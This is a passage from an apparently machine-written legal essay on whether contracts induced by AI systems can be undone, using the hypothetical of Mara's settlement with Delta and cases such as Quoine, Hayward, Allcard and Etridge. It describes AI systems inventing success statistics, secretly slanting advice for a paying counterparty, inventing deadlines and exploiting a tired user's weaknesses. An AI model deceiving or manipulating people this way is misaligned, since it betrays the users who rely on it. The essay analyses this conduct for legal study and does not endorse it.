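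Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test required predicting the future. He would instead have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He found the answer obvious because B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He would have made the contracts voidable, which would have let a court protect any innocent third party who had since bought the Bitcoin. The majority found it artificial to imagine a human looking over trades that both sides had chosen to leave to software.

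The majority's test is hard to apply to Delta's system because nobody wrote the 40% figure into a program, and asking the same question again might produce a different figure. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The company that trained the underlying model knows that the model sometimes invents facts, but it doesn't know about Mara. A fraud claim fits Delta's staff better. If they told the system to quote low success rates regardless of the truth, Delta committed ordinary fraud. If they found invented statistics in earlier chat logs and left the system running to profit from them, the majority's rule about later knowledge should count against Delta too.

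Mara may not need proof that anyone knew about the 40%. If Delta let its system quote success rates while knowing that it had no case data to draw on, Delta knew that those figures lacked the basis they implied. Some versions of fraud in American law cover this kind of recklessness. *Fraud By Residential Real Estate Sellers*, a guide to Texas law from the law firm Lone Star Land Law, includes statements made "without knowledge of [their] truth" in its description of fraud. This is probably Mara's most realistic way to prove fraud, but it would still be difficult, because a court would have to connect Delta's general indifference to a particular sentence that nobody at Delta wrote or read.

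Mance's approach would help her if Delta had recorded a 60% chance of success in its file, since an honest claims manager reading the chat would have seen the error at once. It would help less if Delta had no estimate of its own, because a 40% chance of success is believable, whereas a price 250 times the market rate is obviously wrong.

### Invented facts without fraud

Mara does not have to prove fraud to cancel. The Restatement requires a misrepresentation to be fraudulent *or* material, and it is material if it is likely to induce a reasonable person to agree. The false statistic easily meets this test because it lowered the apparent value of her claim by $20,000. This rule may well matter more than fraud when a model invents facts without anyone's knowledge.

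The English case *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) shows the difference. An elderly solicitor sold his house to a man who was also joining his practice, and told him that the practice brought in about £300 a year, when it brought in far less. The buyer's claim for deceit failed because he had not properly pleaded or proved dishonesty, but the court still let him cancel the purchase because the statement was false.

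Proving fraud still has advantages for the deceived party. It allows a claim for damages for deceit, and under the Restatement a fraudulent statement need not be material. In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 allows a court to refuse cancellation and award damages instead, but only if there was no fraud. Mara might not mind receiving damages instead, since cancelling could leave her worse off.

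Fraud matters most under the UNIDROIT principles. They allow a party to cancel a contract for a mistake that the other side caused, even innocently, but the mistake must be serious and the party must not have been grossly negligent or borne the risk of it. Under the commentary, mistakes about value normally do not count in commercial deals. Delta would argue that anyone who settles a claim takes a risk on its value. Mara would answer that she was wrong about an existing fact, the success rate of past claims. If Delta's system deceived her intentionally, these conditions do not apply.

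### A settlement the payer doubted

A false assertion gives a right to cancel only if it "substantially" contributed to the decision (section 167), but it need not be the only reason. Mara may also have settled because she was tired of the dispute or wanted to avoid a trial. As the figures from the book experiment showed, it can be hard to prove that persuasion decided any one person's choice. Courts make proof easier for victims of false statements, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016).

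Colin Hayward injured his back at work in 1998, and his employer accepted most of the blame. He claimed about £419,000. The employer's insurer, Zurich, had surveillance video from 1999 and argued in its defence that he was exaggerating his injury for money. But it could not prove by how much, and in 2003 it settled for £134,973. Two years later, Hayward's neighbours came forward to say that he had recovered at least a year before the settlement. Zurich sued, and the trial judge found that he had lied about his condition, set the settlement aside and reassessed his damages at £14,720.

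The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because Zurich had not believed Hayward when it paid him. The Supreme Court restored the decision. Zurich had to show that the lies influenced it, and they had, because it feared that a judge would believe them. A victim's doubts may be evidence that a lie had no effect, but they do not defeat the claim by themselves. The court added that a material false statement supports an inference that it induced the victim to agree. This inference is especially strong in cases of fraud and very difficult to rebut. The victim also has no duty to investigate.

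This means Delta could not defeat Mara's claim just by showing that she had other reasons to settle, and Mara would not have to prove that she fully trusted the figure. But Zurich could disbelieve Hayward and still pay because of what he said, since a judge would hear his evidence. No judge was going to hear Delta's 40% figure, so it is hard to see how it influenced Mara unless she thought it might be right.

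Invented facts raise a further complication, because *Hayward* was a fraud case and English courts have been stricter about innocent misstatements. They usually ask whether the party would have made the contract anyway. Mara has reasonably good evidence that she would not have, because the true odds would have given her an obvious reason to hold out for more.

### "This assistant can make mistakes"

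Most chatbots carry a warning of this kind, and Delta would point to it. Whether the warning helps Delta depends partly on the jurisdiction. Under English law, the victim of a false statement does not have to check it, and under the Restatement, ordinary carelessness does not defeat the victim's claim. Texas law protects victims less. According to Lone Star Land Law, when two equally sophisticated parties deal over a home, reliance is justified only if the statement was specific and there were no red flags.

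A standing notice that the system can make mistakes is a weak red flag because it appears beside true and false statements alike, giving Mara no reason to doubt this figure in particular. If anything, a precise percentage looks like the result of an actual count. The notice matters more for a loose forecast, which she should have treated with caution anyway. In *Moffatt*, the airline's website had the correct policy on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

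Delta might do better with a settlement clause stating that Mara did not rely on anything its system told her. *Closing the Door on Fraud Plaintiffs* (Solis, 2019) sorts American states into three groups: some never enforce such clauses, some enforce them only under certain conditions, and some usually enforce them. Texas is in the second group. A general statement that the written contract is the whole agreement offers weaker protection. The contracts in *Sabo* said that no spoken understanding would bind either party, but the court held that this could not keep out evidence of fraud. It reasoned that otherwise anyone could commit fraud safely by adding a sentence to the contract.

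A chatbot's warning differs somewhat from both kinds of clause, because the user sees it but does not agree to it. The closest evidence on how much attention people pay to such warnings comes from the labelled condition of the book experiment, where a warning and labels had no clear effect on what people chose. A court might conclude that relying on a statement despite a warning is normal and therefore reasonable, or that people should read warnings. The first view seems fairer for a specific false statistic, because Delta provided the system so that Mara would take notice of what it told her.

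### Timing and framing

None of this helps Mara much if Delta's system simply waited until she was tired and then told her that refusing would throw away $48,000. Waiting until she was tired is not an assertion. The remark describes her choice badly, because she would keep a claim worth nearly as much. But she knew she would keep the claim, and a court would probably regard the remark as sales talk.

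Mara could argue that Delta should have told her why the offer came so late, but this would probably fail. The duty to correct the other side's mistakes covers mistakes about basic assumptions of the contract, and Mara was not mistaken about her claim, the price or how tired she was. The only thing she didn't know was how Delta was bargaining, and negotiators seldom have to reveal that.

The result changes if the system adds a false deadline, as some AI agents have done in experiments without being instructed to. If it tells her that the offer ends at midnight when Delta has already decided to repeat it in the morning, it misstates Delta's present intention, and she can rely on the reasoning in *Sabo*. She has no claim for misrepresentation if the offer really does end at midnight, however carefully the system timed the offer.

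## Influence without falsehood: undue influence and unfair advantage

If Delta's system presents Mara with a genuine midnight deadline at eleven o'clock, when she is worn out, the message contains nothing false. She may still be able to cancel the contract, because some grounds for cancellation don't require a false statement. They concern how one side obtained the other's agreement, or how lopsided the result is. Undue influence is the ground that best fits her case.

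### Pressure and trust

Section 177 of the Restatement defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who either is under the persuader's domination or has a relationship with the persuader that justifies them in assuming he will not act against their welfare. The resulting contract is voidable.

The standard American case of a person being overwhelmed is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (California Court of Appeal, 1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, for alleged homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had gone about 40 hours without sleep when the district's superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat. They told him they wanted to help him, that he had no time to see a lawyer, and that unless he resigned at once the district would dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned, then tried to get his job back after the charges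 failed. The appeal court held that his complaint did not adequately allege duress or fraud, but let him go to trial on undue influence.

The court listed the usual signs of "overpersuasion": raising the matter at an unusual time, completing it in an unusual place, insisting on finishing at once, dwelling on the dangers of delay, using several persuaders against one person, leaving that person without advisers, and saying there is no time to find any. One or two of these signs prove little, but several together may be enough to show overpersuasion.

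*Allcard v Skinner* (English Court of Appeal, 1887) concerned a gift made within a relationship of trust. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave its superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000. The order's rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Nobody had bullied Miss Allcard into the gift, but the court held that Miss Skinner could not have kept the money if Miss Allcard had challenged the gift in time. She lost because she had waited about six years after leaving the order. One of the judges, Nathaniel Lindley, wrote that the doctrine of undue influence grew out of the need to deal with "insidious forms of spiritual tyranny".

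English law offers two ways to prove undue influence, set out in Stefano Faraoni's doctoral thesis, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024). A claimant can prove *actual* undue influence by showing that the other party was able to influence her, did so improperly, and so brought about the transaction. Or she can rely on a *presumption* of undue influence by showing a relationship of influence and a transaction that "calls for explanation". The burden then moves to the stronger party, who must show, in the Australian version described in CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence*, that the weaker party acted voluntarily and understood what she was doing. The stronger party usually does this with evidence that the weaker party had independent advice.

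The requirement of a suspicious deal as well as a relationship is very old. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Undue Influence*, European lawyers building on Roman law let judges release people from agreements made out of reverence for someone, such as a wife's for her husband, but only if the deal was also unfair or the revered person was violent.

### Can an AI adviser be a trusted party?

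Courts presume influence in some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient. They do not presume it between a person and her chatbot, so Mara would have to prove that she had placed the same kind of trust in her assistant as a client places in a solicitor. Faraoni notes that English courts allow claimants to prove such trust outside the established categories, and that since *Goldsworthy v Brickell* (1987) a claimant need not show that the other party dominated her.

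The facts might well support her. She may have told the assistant about her debts and her fear of the witness box, and asked it what to do at every stage. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which discusses conversational agents as possible fiduciaries, describes a fiduciary relationship as one where expertise puts one side in a position to take advantage of the other. A lay claimant asking an assistant what her case is worth fits that description. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not change much, because she could still assume that it is on her side. That assumption is less justified if the service discloses that it earns its money from firms like Delta.

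It is hard to say that software can abuse someone's trust. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. But *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) observes that an AI companion's provider decides, from outside the conversation, how it responds. Mara confides in the assistant, and the provider controls how it uses what she tells it. A court could therefore ask whether the provider invited her trust and then misused it, without deciding whether software can be loyal.

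Companies have lost cases on this basis. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), an elderly farmer relied on his bank for advice, and the bank took a charge over his farmhouse to secure the debts of his son's company. The Court of Appeal set the charge aside because the bank had a conflict of interest and had not made sure he got independent advice. An assistant whose provider has a deal with Delta has a similar conflict, which, unlike the bank's, is secret.

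LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* summarises a Maine case even closer to Mara's. People acting secretly for the buyers persuaded a woman with a history of psychiatric illness to sell her land far too cheaply and without a lawyer. The court adopted section 177 and held the contract voidable. Mara's assistant would have the same kind of concealed allegiance, although Mara is not ill and her price is not nearly as bad.

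Mara would find it harder to persuade a court to treat all AI assistants as fiduciaries. Marks recounts in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a proposal to make digital platforms "information fiduciaries" influenced academics for more than a decade but never took hold in law. Mara would do better to prove what her own assistant led her to believe.

None of this helps her against Delta's own negotiating AI. She knew it worked for the other side, so she had no reason to think it would protect her interests. A shared mediator is an intermediate case, because she could expect it to be neutral but not to favor her.

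### Does $48,000 call for explanation?

Lindley's test in *Allcard* was whether friendship, charity or other ordinary motives could reasonably account for the gift. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords preferred this wording to later ones. Such motives could not easily account for a woman giving away most of what she owned, but a claimant might settle a $100,000 claim for $48,000 because she dislikes risk, needs the money this year, or dreads being cross-examined.

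A judge would not know that the deal was poor without evidence of Mara's odds of winning at trial. If an expert convinces the court that they were 60%, her $48,000 settlement is 80% of the $60,000 that she could expect, on average, from a judgment. The settlement looks much worse as a share of the gains from settling, because Mara received only $3,000, or 10%, of the $30,000 that the parties saved by avoiding a trial. But tough bargainers quite often take most of the gains, and courts do not supervise how parties split them. The presumption would probably not arise at $48,000, though it very likely would at $10,000.

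Mara does not need the presumption if she can prove actual undue influence. The House of Lords held in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993) that a victim who proves it need not show any disadvantage. The presumption is useful because influence between people leaves few traces, and no court could recover what Miss Skinner said to Miss Allcard in private. Actual proof matters more with AI, where more evidence may survive. Mara's assistant may have a complete log, and its provider may have the instructions and the contract with Delta. If those documents show that the assistant slanted its advice to save Delta money, the price becomes evidence of motive and damage, and Mara does not have to show that it was suspicious in itself.

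### Duress, unconscionability and gross disparity

The neighbouring doctrines are less promising. Duress by threat, under sections 175 and 176 of the Restatement, requires an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative. Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability* follows those sections with a hard example, *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018). Paul and Alice Leffmann, German Jews who had fled to Fascist Italy, sold a Picasso in 1938 for $13,200, well below its value, to pay for their escape. A federal court in New York dismissed the claim to recover it because the pressure on them had not come from the buyers. An appeal court later upheld the dismissal on the ground of delay. A claimant who was tired and wanted the dispute to end falls well short of duress. Delta's only threat was to stop negotiating, which it was entitled to do, and Mara had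 an alternative worth $45,000.

Unconscionability in English law requires a serious disadvantage on one side, morally culpable exploitation of it by the other, and an oppressive result. Faraoni gives the example of *Clark v Malpas* (1862), in which a sick old man of limited intelligence sold his property in a hurry, for too little and without advice. American courts also tend to look for both a flaw in the bargaining and terms that unreasonably favour the stronger party. Mara can argue that the system exploited a disadvantage, because it read her messages and detected when she was weakest. But she would struggle to show that the terms were bad enough, because settling a claim like hers for $48,000 is not oppressive.

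The nearest rule in the UNIDROIT principles is article 3.2.7, on gross disparity. It applies where a contract unjustifiably gives one party an excessive advantage, and it directs courts to consider whether that party took unfair advantage of the other's dependence, urgent needs, inexperience or "lack of bargaining skill". The last phrase could describe people who bargain against AI. But the commentary in UNIDROIT's *Grounds for Avoidance* requires a disparity great enough to shock the conscience of a reasonable person, and says that even a considerable gap between value and price is not enough. Its example of gross disparity is a manufacturer that sells an outdated assembly line to an inexperienced government agency for the price of a modern one.

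These doctrines are hard for Mara to use partly because any settlement inside the bargaining range gives her at least the $45,000 that a trial is worth to her, which is 75% of the average judgment. Few judges would find a discount of a quarter shocking. This protection disappears when costs are large compared with the claim. If Mara were claiming $20,000 with the same odds and the same costs, her average judgment would be $12,000 and a trial would leave her $3,000 worse off. A settlement of $500 would then be better for her than a trial or dropping the claim, even though it would be only about 4% of the average judgment. Courts applying these doctrines should therefore be more suspicious of very low settlements of small claims, which are also the disputes in which people are most likely to use a cheap AI system rather than a lawyer.

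Gross disparity is hard to prove, but its remedy would suit Mara. If the other conditions hold, a court can adapt the contract to reasonable commercial standards at the request of either side. She could therefore ask for a higher payment and keep the settlement.

### Faraoni's argument for a new doctrine

Faraoni thinks these gaps have a common cause. His main example is a man who sleeps badly but refuses on principle to take pills. A company that sells sleeping pills has collected data showing that he spends money when his baby's safety is at stake, buys late in the process of reading reviews, and responds to blue, his father's favourite colour. Its AI system shows him real news about accidents involving tired parents. After several nights of three hours' sleep, just before a long drive with the baby, he sees an advertisement saying that a man must be strong to protect his family. The link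 leads to a blue page with his card details already filled in, and he buys the pills at an ordinary price.

Nobody lied to him or threatened him, and he is pleased with his purchase. Faraoni calls this computational manipulation, and argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI system can give a person a motive to contract without deceiving them, by learning what triggers their quick, instinctive thinking and arranging what they see accordingly.
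2. Contract law treats a party's motives as irrelevant.
3. Existing doctrines therefore miss this kind of influence. Misrepresentation needs a falsehood, duress needs a threat that the victim perceives, undue influence needs a relationship and a deal that calls for explanation, and unconscionability needs a deal that shocks the court.
4. People have a right to form their own thoughts, so a court should be able to examine how a motive arose when AI may have manufactured it.
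5. A contract produced in this way should be "para-void", a category between void and voidable.

A para-void contract is one that only the manipulated person can challenge. If she does, the court treats it as never having existed, even if an innocent third party has since acquired rights under it. To make the claim provable, Faraoni suggests two presumptions. If a company's privacy policy mentions personalisation and cognitive profiling, the court would presume that the company had used manipulative AI, and from this it would presume that the consent was defective. The company could rebut both presumptions by opening its systems to the court.

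Faraoni has since developed the proposal in an article, *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), and a book, *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation*. The book's abstract keeps the central idea that motive should count towards consent, and adds legislative reforms. The bookseller Wildy's listing for November 2026 gives the chapter on solutions a new title, "A Multi-layered Response to Computational Manipulation". The word "para-void" doesn't appear in either abstract or in the list of chapters. That doesn't prove he has dropped it, but the proposal no longer seems to rely only on a court-made category.

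### Can AI supply a motive without deceiving?

There is good evidence that AI can influence people without lying to them. In the experiment with sponsored books, the assistants more than doubled the rate of sponsored choices while making few claims that the catalogue could disprove. The evidence is weaker for Faraoni's mechanism, which relies on a detailed profile of one person's weaknesses. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the adviser's hidden aim accounted for most of the harm, whether or not the adviser also used psychological tactics. A doctrine based on disloyalty would cover such an aim without needing a theory of instinctive thinking.

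"Without deceiving" also covers fewer cases than it first seems to. Everything Mara's assistant tells her may be true, but an adviser who takes the other side's money without telling her misleads her about what sort of advice she is getting. If the relationship is one of trust, not disclosing the payment may already count as misrepresentation. The pill seller never pretended to be the man's adviser, so his case is a purer example of influence without deception than hers.

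### Is contract law blind to motives?

Courts largely disregard why someone wants a thing. A buyer who orders a wedding cake has to pay for it even if the wedding is called off. Faraoni cites a remark in an English case, *Chartbrook* (2009), that contract "is not about what is in people's heads".

But that remark was about what a contract means, and courts take a different approach when they decide whether to undo one. The decision in *Hayward* depended on what had influenced an insurer to pay. In *Sabo*, the issue was what the company's president secretly intended. Faraoni's account of undue influence says that nineteenth-century judges asked how an intention was produced as well as whether it existed. Courts mostly ignore the motive itself, such as a wish to sleep better or be done with a lawsuit, but they give a fair amount of attention to its source, at least where the source is a lie,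 a threat or an abuse of trust.

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, goes further, arguing that the outward test of assent is best understood as a rule about evidence and that only what people actually intend can justify enforcing contracts. If he is right, looking into a party's motive does not depart from principle, though the practical reasons for relying on outward signs remain. Civil-law courts have long asked about an obligation's *cause*, roughly the reason for it, which is usually more objective than a party's private motive. France removed cause from its civil code in 2016, but Bargelli (2025), in *The Cause of the Contract in French and Italian Law*, reports that French scholars consider the change more one of wording than of substance.

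Faraoni's proposal therefore needs restating. Courts would need to add one more source to the list of improper ones and explain what makes it improper, but they would not have to make motives relevant in general.

### How far the old doctrines stretch

Faraoni gives two reasons why undue influence cannot cover computational manipulation. One is that the victim does not perceive any interaction, so there is no relationship to abuse. This is persuasive for the pill buyer, who was manipulated through search results and news feeds. It is much less persuasive for anyone who talks to an AI intermediary. Mara knows that she has an adviser but not whom the adviser serves. The doctrine has also never required the victim to notice the influence. Miss Allcard, for example, presumably thought that her gift was an expression of her faith.

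The other reason is that the deal must call for explanation, which would exclude everyday purchases. But under *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, that requirement applies only when undue influence is presumed, so a claimant who can prove the influence directly does not have to meet it. Faraoni reports this rule but does not use it when he applies the doctrine to AI.

The strongest case for relying on existing doctrine comes from Australia. In the *Journal of Equity* (volume 14, part 3), Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead observe that algorithms seem trustworthy and that people rely on them when contracting. They see the danger as a lack of independent and fully informed decision-making, which is what undue influence addresses, and they ask whether the doctrine can adapt to work alongside regulation. There is good reason to think it can. In *Tate v Williamson* (1866), Lord Chelmsford said the courts had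 taken care "not to fetter this useful jurisdiction" by defining its exact limits, and the judges who first applied it to parents and clergy were not working from a closed list. For a judge who already accepts that a bank can abuse a farmer's trust, applying the doctrine to an AI provider would be a small extension.

That step does not help the pill buyer, who trusted nobody. Keren, in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, wants courts to loosen the doctrine's usual requirement of a close relationship so that it can deal with digital manipulation. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, compare Australia, England and Singapore and conclude that unconscionability also needs reshaping. They argue for statutory versions of it. These writers agree with Faraoni that there is a gap. It affects people whom a stranger or an opponent steers, without falsehood,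 into a deal at a normal price. Mara is one of them only if Delta's own AI steered her.

### Where lawful marketing ends

Filling that gap requires distinguishing manipulation from selling. In *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, Tjong Tjin Tai (2023) points out that contract law has always allowed presentation and sales skill to influence buyers, but that there is hardly any theory of why it does or where the limit lies. He suggests that influences with a "structural character" may need stronger regulation, while traditional sales techniques do not. A design that steers choices acts on every user every time, whereas a salesman's performance varies and customers can leave his shop. The design's owner can also test thousands of versions to find the most effective one.

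This is a sensible reason for regulating such designs, but a judge cannot tell from it which contracts to cancel, because the same structure is present whether or not the person would have bought anyway.

Mik (2016), in *The Erosion of Autonomy in Online Consumer Transactions*, comes closer to a test. Since nobody chooses free from all influence, she asks whether the person could recognise the influence and neutralise it. This distinguishes two cases that otherwise look alike. If Delta's system makes Mara an offer late at night and leaves it open, Mara can neutralise the timing by waiting until morning to decide. If her own assistant is slanting its advice, waiting does not help, because in the morning she will ask the same assistant whether the offer is good.

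*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) instead proposes a rule based on context, which would prohibit undisclosed promotion in conversations that imitate a human relationship. This rule would be easier to apply than a test of what one person could resist. It would cover the disloyal assistant, whose promotion of Delta's offer is disguised as personal advice, but not Delta's openly commercial system.

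### What relevant motives would do to ordinary bargains

Faraoni's own approach is less workable, mainly because of the presumptions. Privacy policies that mention personalisation are very common. Suppose that 1,000 people contract with companies that have such policies, and that manipulation produced 50 of the contracts. The other 950 are innocent, but if one were challenged, the company would have to prove that. If companies could not do so for even one in ten, perhaps because they had deleted old logs, 95 honest contracts could be cancelled, nearly twice the number of manipulated ones. People seldom sue over a packet of pills, but they do sue over houses and settlements, and they would be most tempted to do so when the market had moved against them.

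Faraoni counts some of this uncertainty as a benefit. He argues that a company can budget for a fine, but not for the risk that any of its contracts might be set aside at any time. He is right, and this is an advantage over regulation alone, including the EU's ban on certain manipulative AI. But the other party to an honest contract can't budget for that risk either. A settlement is worth paying for because it ends the dispute, and Delta would offer less for one that Mara could reopen ten years later by pointing to a privacy policy.

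The para-void category also adds fairly little to voidability. Faraoni worries that if a contract is merely voidable, a victim who never notices the manipulation will lose the right to cancel, or will affirm the contract while still under the influence. But the ordinary rules on delay and affirmation already allow for both situations. The main practical difference is that if the contract is para-void, an innocent third party would lose what they had bought. In Mara's case, where only money changed hands, the two categories would have much the same effect. In other cases, it is hard to see why someone who bought a house in good faith should lose it because of a manipulation they had nothing to do with.

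Under a more modest reform, courts could treat proven, concealed exploitation of a person's known weaknesses as unfair persuasion and make the contract voidable. They could also require a company to produce its logs once the claimant had some evidence beyond a standard policy. This would protect the pill buyer if he could find out what had happened, and it would not affect ordinary advertising.

### The late offer again

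If Delta's own AI made the late offer and the remark about throwing away $48,000, Mara's claim of undue influence is weak compared with the one in *Odorizzi*. The offer came at an unusual hour and the remark stressed what she would lose by refusing, but she was at home, faced only one persuader, and could have closed the chat. The settlement almost certainly binds her. Her claim would be stronger if the system had kept messaging her for hours, detected from her replies that she had not slept for two nights, and told her there was no time to call a lawyer. A court might then find that the system had worn her down to the point of domination, although her ability to switch off her phone would weaken her case.

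The result could be different if her own assistant used the same words. If its provider was working for Delta, the assistant used her trust to choose the moment when she was least able to resist, which is fairly clearly unfair persuasion. But $48,000 was $3,000 better than a trial, and a loyal adviser might also have urged her to take it before it lapsed. A court cannot tell from the chat alone which kind of adviser she had, so she needs the provider's instructions to the system or its agreement with Delta.

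Secret instructions to the shared mediator to favour low settlements would betray the neutrality Mara relied on, so she could argue undue influence, subject to what Delta knew. The most doubtful case is the mediator whose training merely left it with a tendency to favour quick settlements, because nobody set out to take advantage of her. In *Allcard*, Henry Cotton said that where a relationship of influence exists, the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, whether or not the recipient did anything wrong. That reasoning would help Mara. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 in essence*, more recent English cases tend to justify the doctrine by the defendant's unconscientious conduct. That would not help her unless the provider had seen the tendency in testing and released the mediator anyway.

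## When the counterparty did not know of the influence

If a shared mediator steered Mara on its provider's secret instructions, she has a good complaint against the provider. Her contract is with Delta, though, and Delta may have known nothing about it. Cancelling the settlement would give Mara back her claim by taking away something that Delta bargained for honestly. A trial costs Delta $75,000 on average, so losing a $48,000 settlement leaves it $27,000 worse off. It may also have changed its position in the meantime. Suppose it let its lawyers go and lost touch with its main witness, so that Mara's chance of winning has risen from 60% to 70%. A trial now costs Delta

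0.7 × $100,000 + $15,000 = $85,000,

which is $10,000 more than if it had never settled. Getting its $48,000 back does not repair that.

Enforcing the settlement, by contrast, holds Mara to a decision that somebody else distorted and lets Delta keep a gain it did nothing to earn. Legal systems differ in how they weigh what Delta knew and what it has done since signing when deciding whether to enforce.

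### Three ways to divide the risk

Section 164(2) of the Restatement covers misrepresentation by someone who is not a party to the contract, and section 177(3) covers undue influence by such a person. Under both, a court would go through the same steps:

1. Did the outsider's misrepresentation or undue influence induce Mara to agree? If not, the settlement binds her.
2. Did Delta act in bad faith, or have reason to know of the wrong? If so, she can cancel.
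3. If not, had Delta already given value or materially relied on the settlement? If so, it binds her. Otherwise she can cancel.

The principle is old. Page writes in *By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted* that a victim can escape the agreement if the beneficiary gave nothing of value or had notice of the influence, even if the persuader was not acting for the beneficiary.

It is unclear whether Delta gave "value" when it signed and promised to pay $48,000. If a promise is enough, the exception protects almost every bargain as soon as it is made. But the exception resembles the rule that protects innocent buyers of property, under which a promise to pay has traditionally not been enough. Delta is probably protected only once it has paid or done something else in reliance on the deal.

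Under the UNIDROIT principles, the first question is whether Delta is responsible for the outsider. If it is, article 3.2.8(1) treats the outsider's fraud as Delta's own, whatever Delta knew. According to the commentary, a party is responsible for its agents and also for people who act for its benefit on their own initiative. That second group could be large. For example, a provider might secretly push claimants towards low settlements in the hope that companies like Delta will bring it more business. The provider would arguably be acting for Delta's benefit, even though Delta never asked it to.

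If Delta is not responsible for the outsider, article 3.2.8(2) lets Mara cancel when Delta knew or ought to have known of the wrong, or when it has not yet reasonably acted in reliance on the contract. According to the commentary, a party who has done nothing in reliance is "not in need of protection". Giving value is not a separate defence here, though paying the settlement would presumably count as acting in reliance. Under these principles, Mara cancels by giving notice, without going to court, and the notice takes effect when it reaches Delta. Her right to cancel may therefore depend on whether the notice arrives before Delta first acts on the contract.

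English law gives the innocent counterparty more protection. In the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), Lord Nicholls described the traditional position that an outsider's undue influence released the victim from a bargain only if the other party was "privy to the conduct". A party has no general duty to check whether the other side agreed freely, and an innocent party is protected whether or not it has relied on the deal.

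Suppose Mara signs on Monday, learns on Tuesday that the mediator's provider deceived her, and is due to receive her money on Friday. On Tuesday she can probably cancel under the Restatement and the UNIDROIT principles if Delta has not yet acted on the agreement, but under English law she is already bound. Once she has been paid on Friday, she is probably bound under all three. The English result on Tuesday is hard to defend, because if she cancelled then, Delta would lose only a good price that it got through somebody else's fraud.

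### O'Brien, Etridge and the bank's steps

English law makes one large exception, developed to protect people's homes. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) describes the case that began it, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993). A husband wanted a bigger overdraft for a company in which he had an interest, and the bank wanted a second mortgage on the home he shared with his wife. He falsely told her that the mortgage was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading the document or seeing a lawyer. According to CAUL OER Collective's *Third party as agent*, a bank manager had given instructions about the documents, but nobody properly explained them to her. When the overdraft passed £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full.

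The husband had deceived his wife, but she needed a remedy against the bank. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that she would have one if the husband had acted as the bank's agent, or if the bank had actual or constructive notice of the deception. (A person has *constructive notice* of a fact when the law treats them as knowing it.) The bank was put on inquiry because a wife gains nothing, on the face of it, by guaranteeing her husband's debts, and because there is a substantial risk that a husband has wronged his wife to get such a guarantee. The bank had not taken reasonable steps to make sure her consent was properly obtained, so it had constructive notice and could enforce the mortgage only up to £60,000.

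*CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, decided at the same time, had the opposite result. Mr Pitt had used undue influence to make his wife remortgage their home so that he could buy shares. But the stated purpose of the loan was to buy a second home, and the lender paid the money to the couple jointly. The lender saw an ordinary loan to a couple, so it could enforce the mortgage even though Mrs Pitt had proved undue influence.

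O'Brien led to a great deal of litigation, and in *Etridge* the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. Seven were disputes between wives and lenders, and the eighth was a wife's claim against a solicitor. Lord Nicholls simplified the trigger. A bank is on inquiry whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, whatever it knows about their marriage, and the same applies whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor is not commercial. He admitted that "on inquiry" was a misnomer, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It has to do the following:

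1. Write to the wife directly, telling her that it will require a solicitor's confirmation that she has had the documents explained to her, and that afterwards she should not be able to dispute that they bind her.
2. Ask her to choose the solicitor, who may also be her husband's, and wait for her answer.
3. Send the solicitor the financial details, including the husband's present debts and the terms of the new loan. If he will not allow this, the deal cannot go ahead.
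4. Tell the solicitor if it suspects that the husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely.
5. Get the solicitor's written confirmation.

The solicitor must meet the wife without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home, how much she could owe, and that the choice is hers. The solicitor then asks whether she wants to go ahead, but does not have to approve of the deal. If the advice is bad, she can sue the solicitor. The bank is still protected unless it knew, or ought to have realised, that she had not been properly advised.

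Counsel for the wives argued that such advice was often a charade. The Lords accepted that their scheme would not stop every husband from bullying his wife, and settled for reducing the risk without burdening lenders heavily. Mrs Etridge lost her appeal, but Mrs Wallace won hers because the solicitor on whom the bank relied had never acted for her.

In *Waller-Edwards*, a man had used undue influence to get his partner to join in a remortgage of about £384,000. The bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay off his car loan and credit card. The lower courts judged the transaction as a whole and thought that just over a tenth of the loan was too little to put the bank on inquiry. The UK Supreme Court kept the test for mixed loans simple, holding that any more than a trivial element of guarantee puts the bank on inquiry.

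### What would put Delta on inquiry?

These rules would not automatically apply to Delta. They cover guarantees, where one person takes on a debt and visibly gets nothing for it, but Mara got $48,000. If a court looked at the deal from Delta's side, as English courts do with banks, the deal would look more like the Pitts' joint loan than Mrs O'Brien's mortgage.

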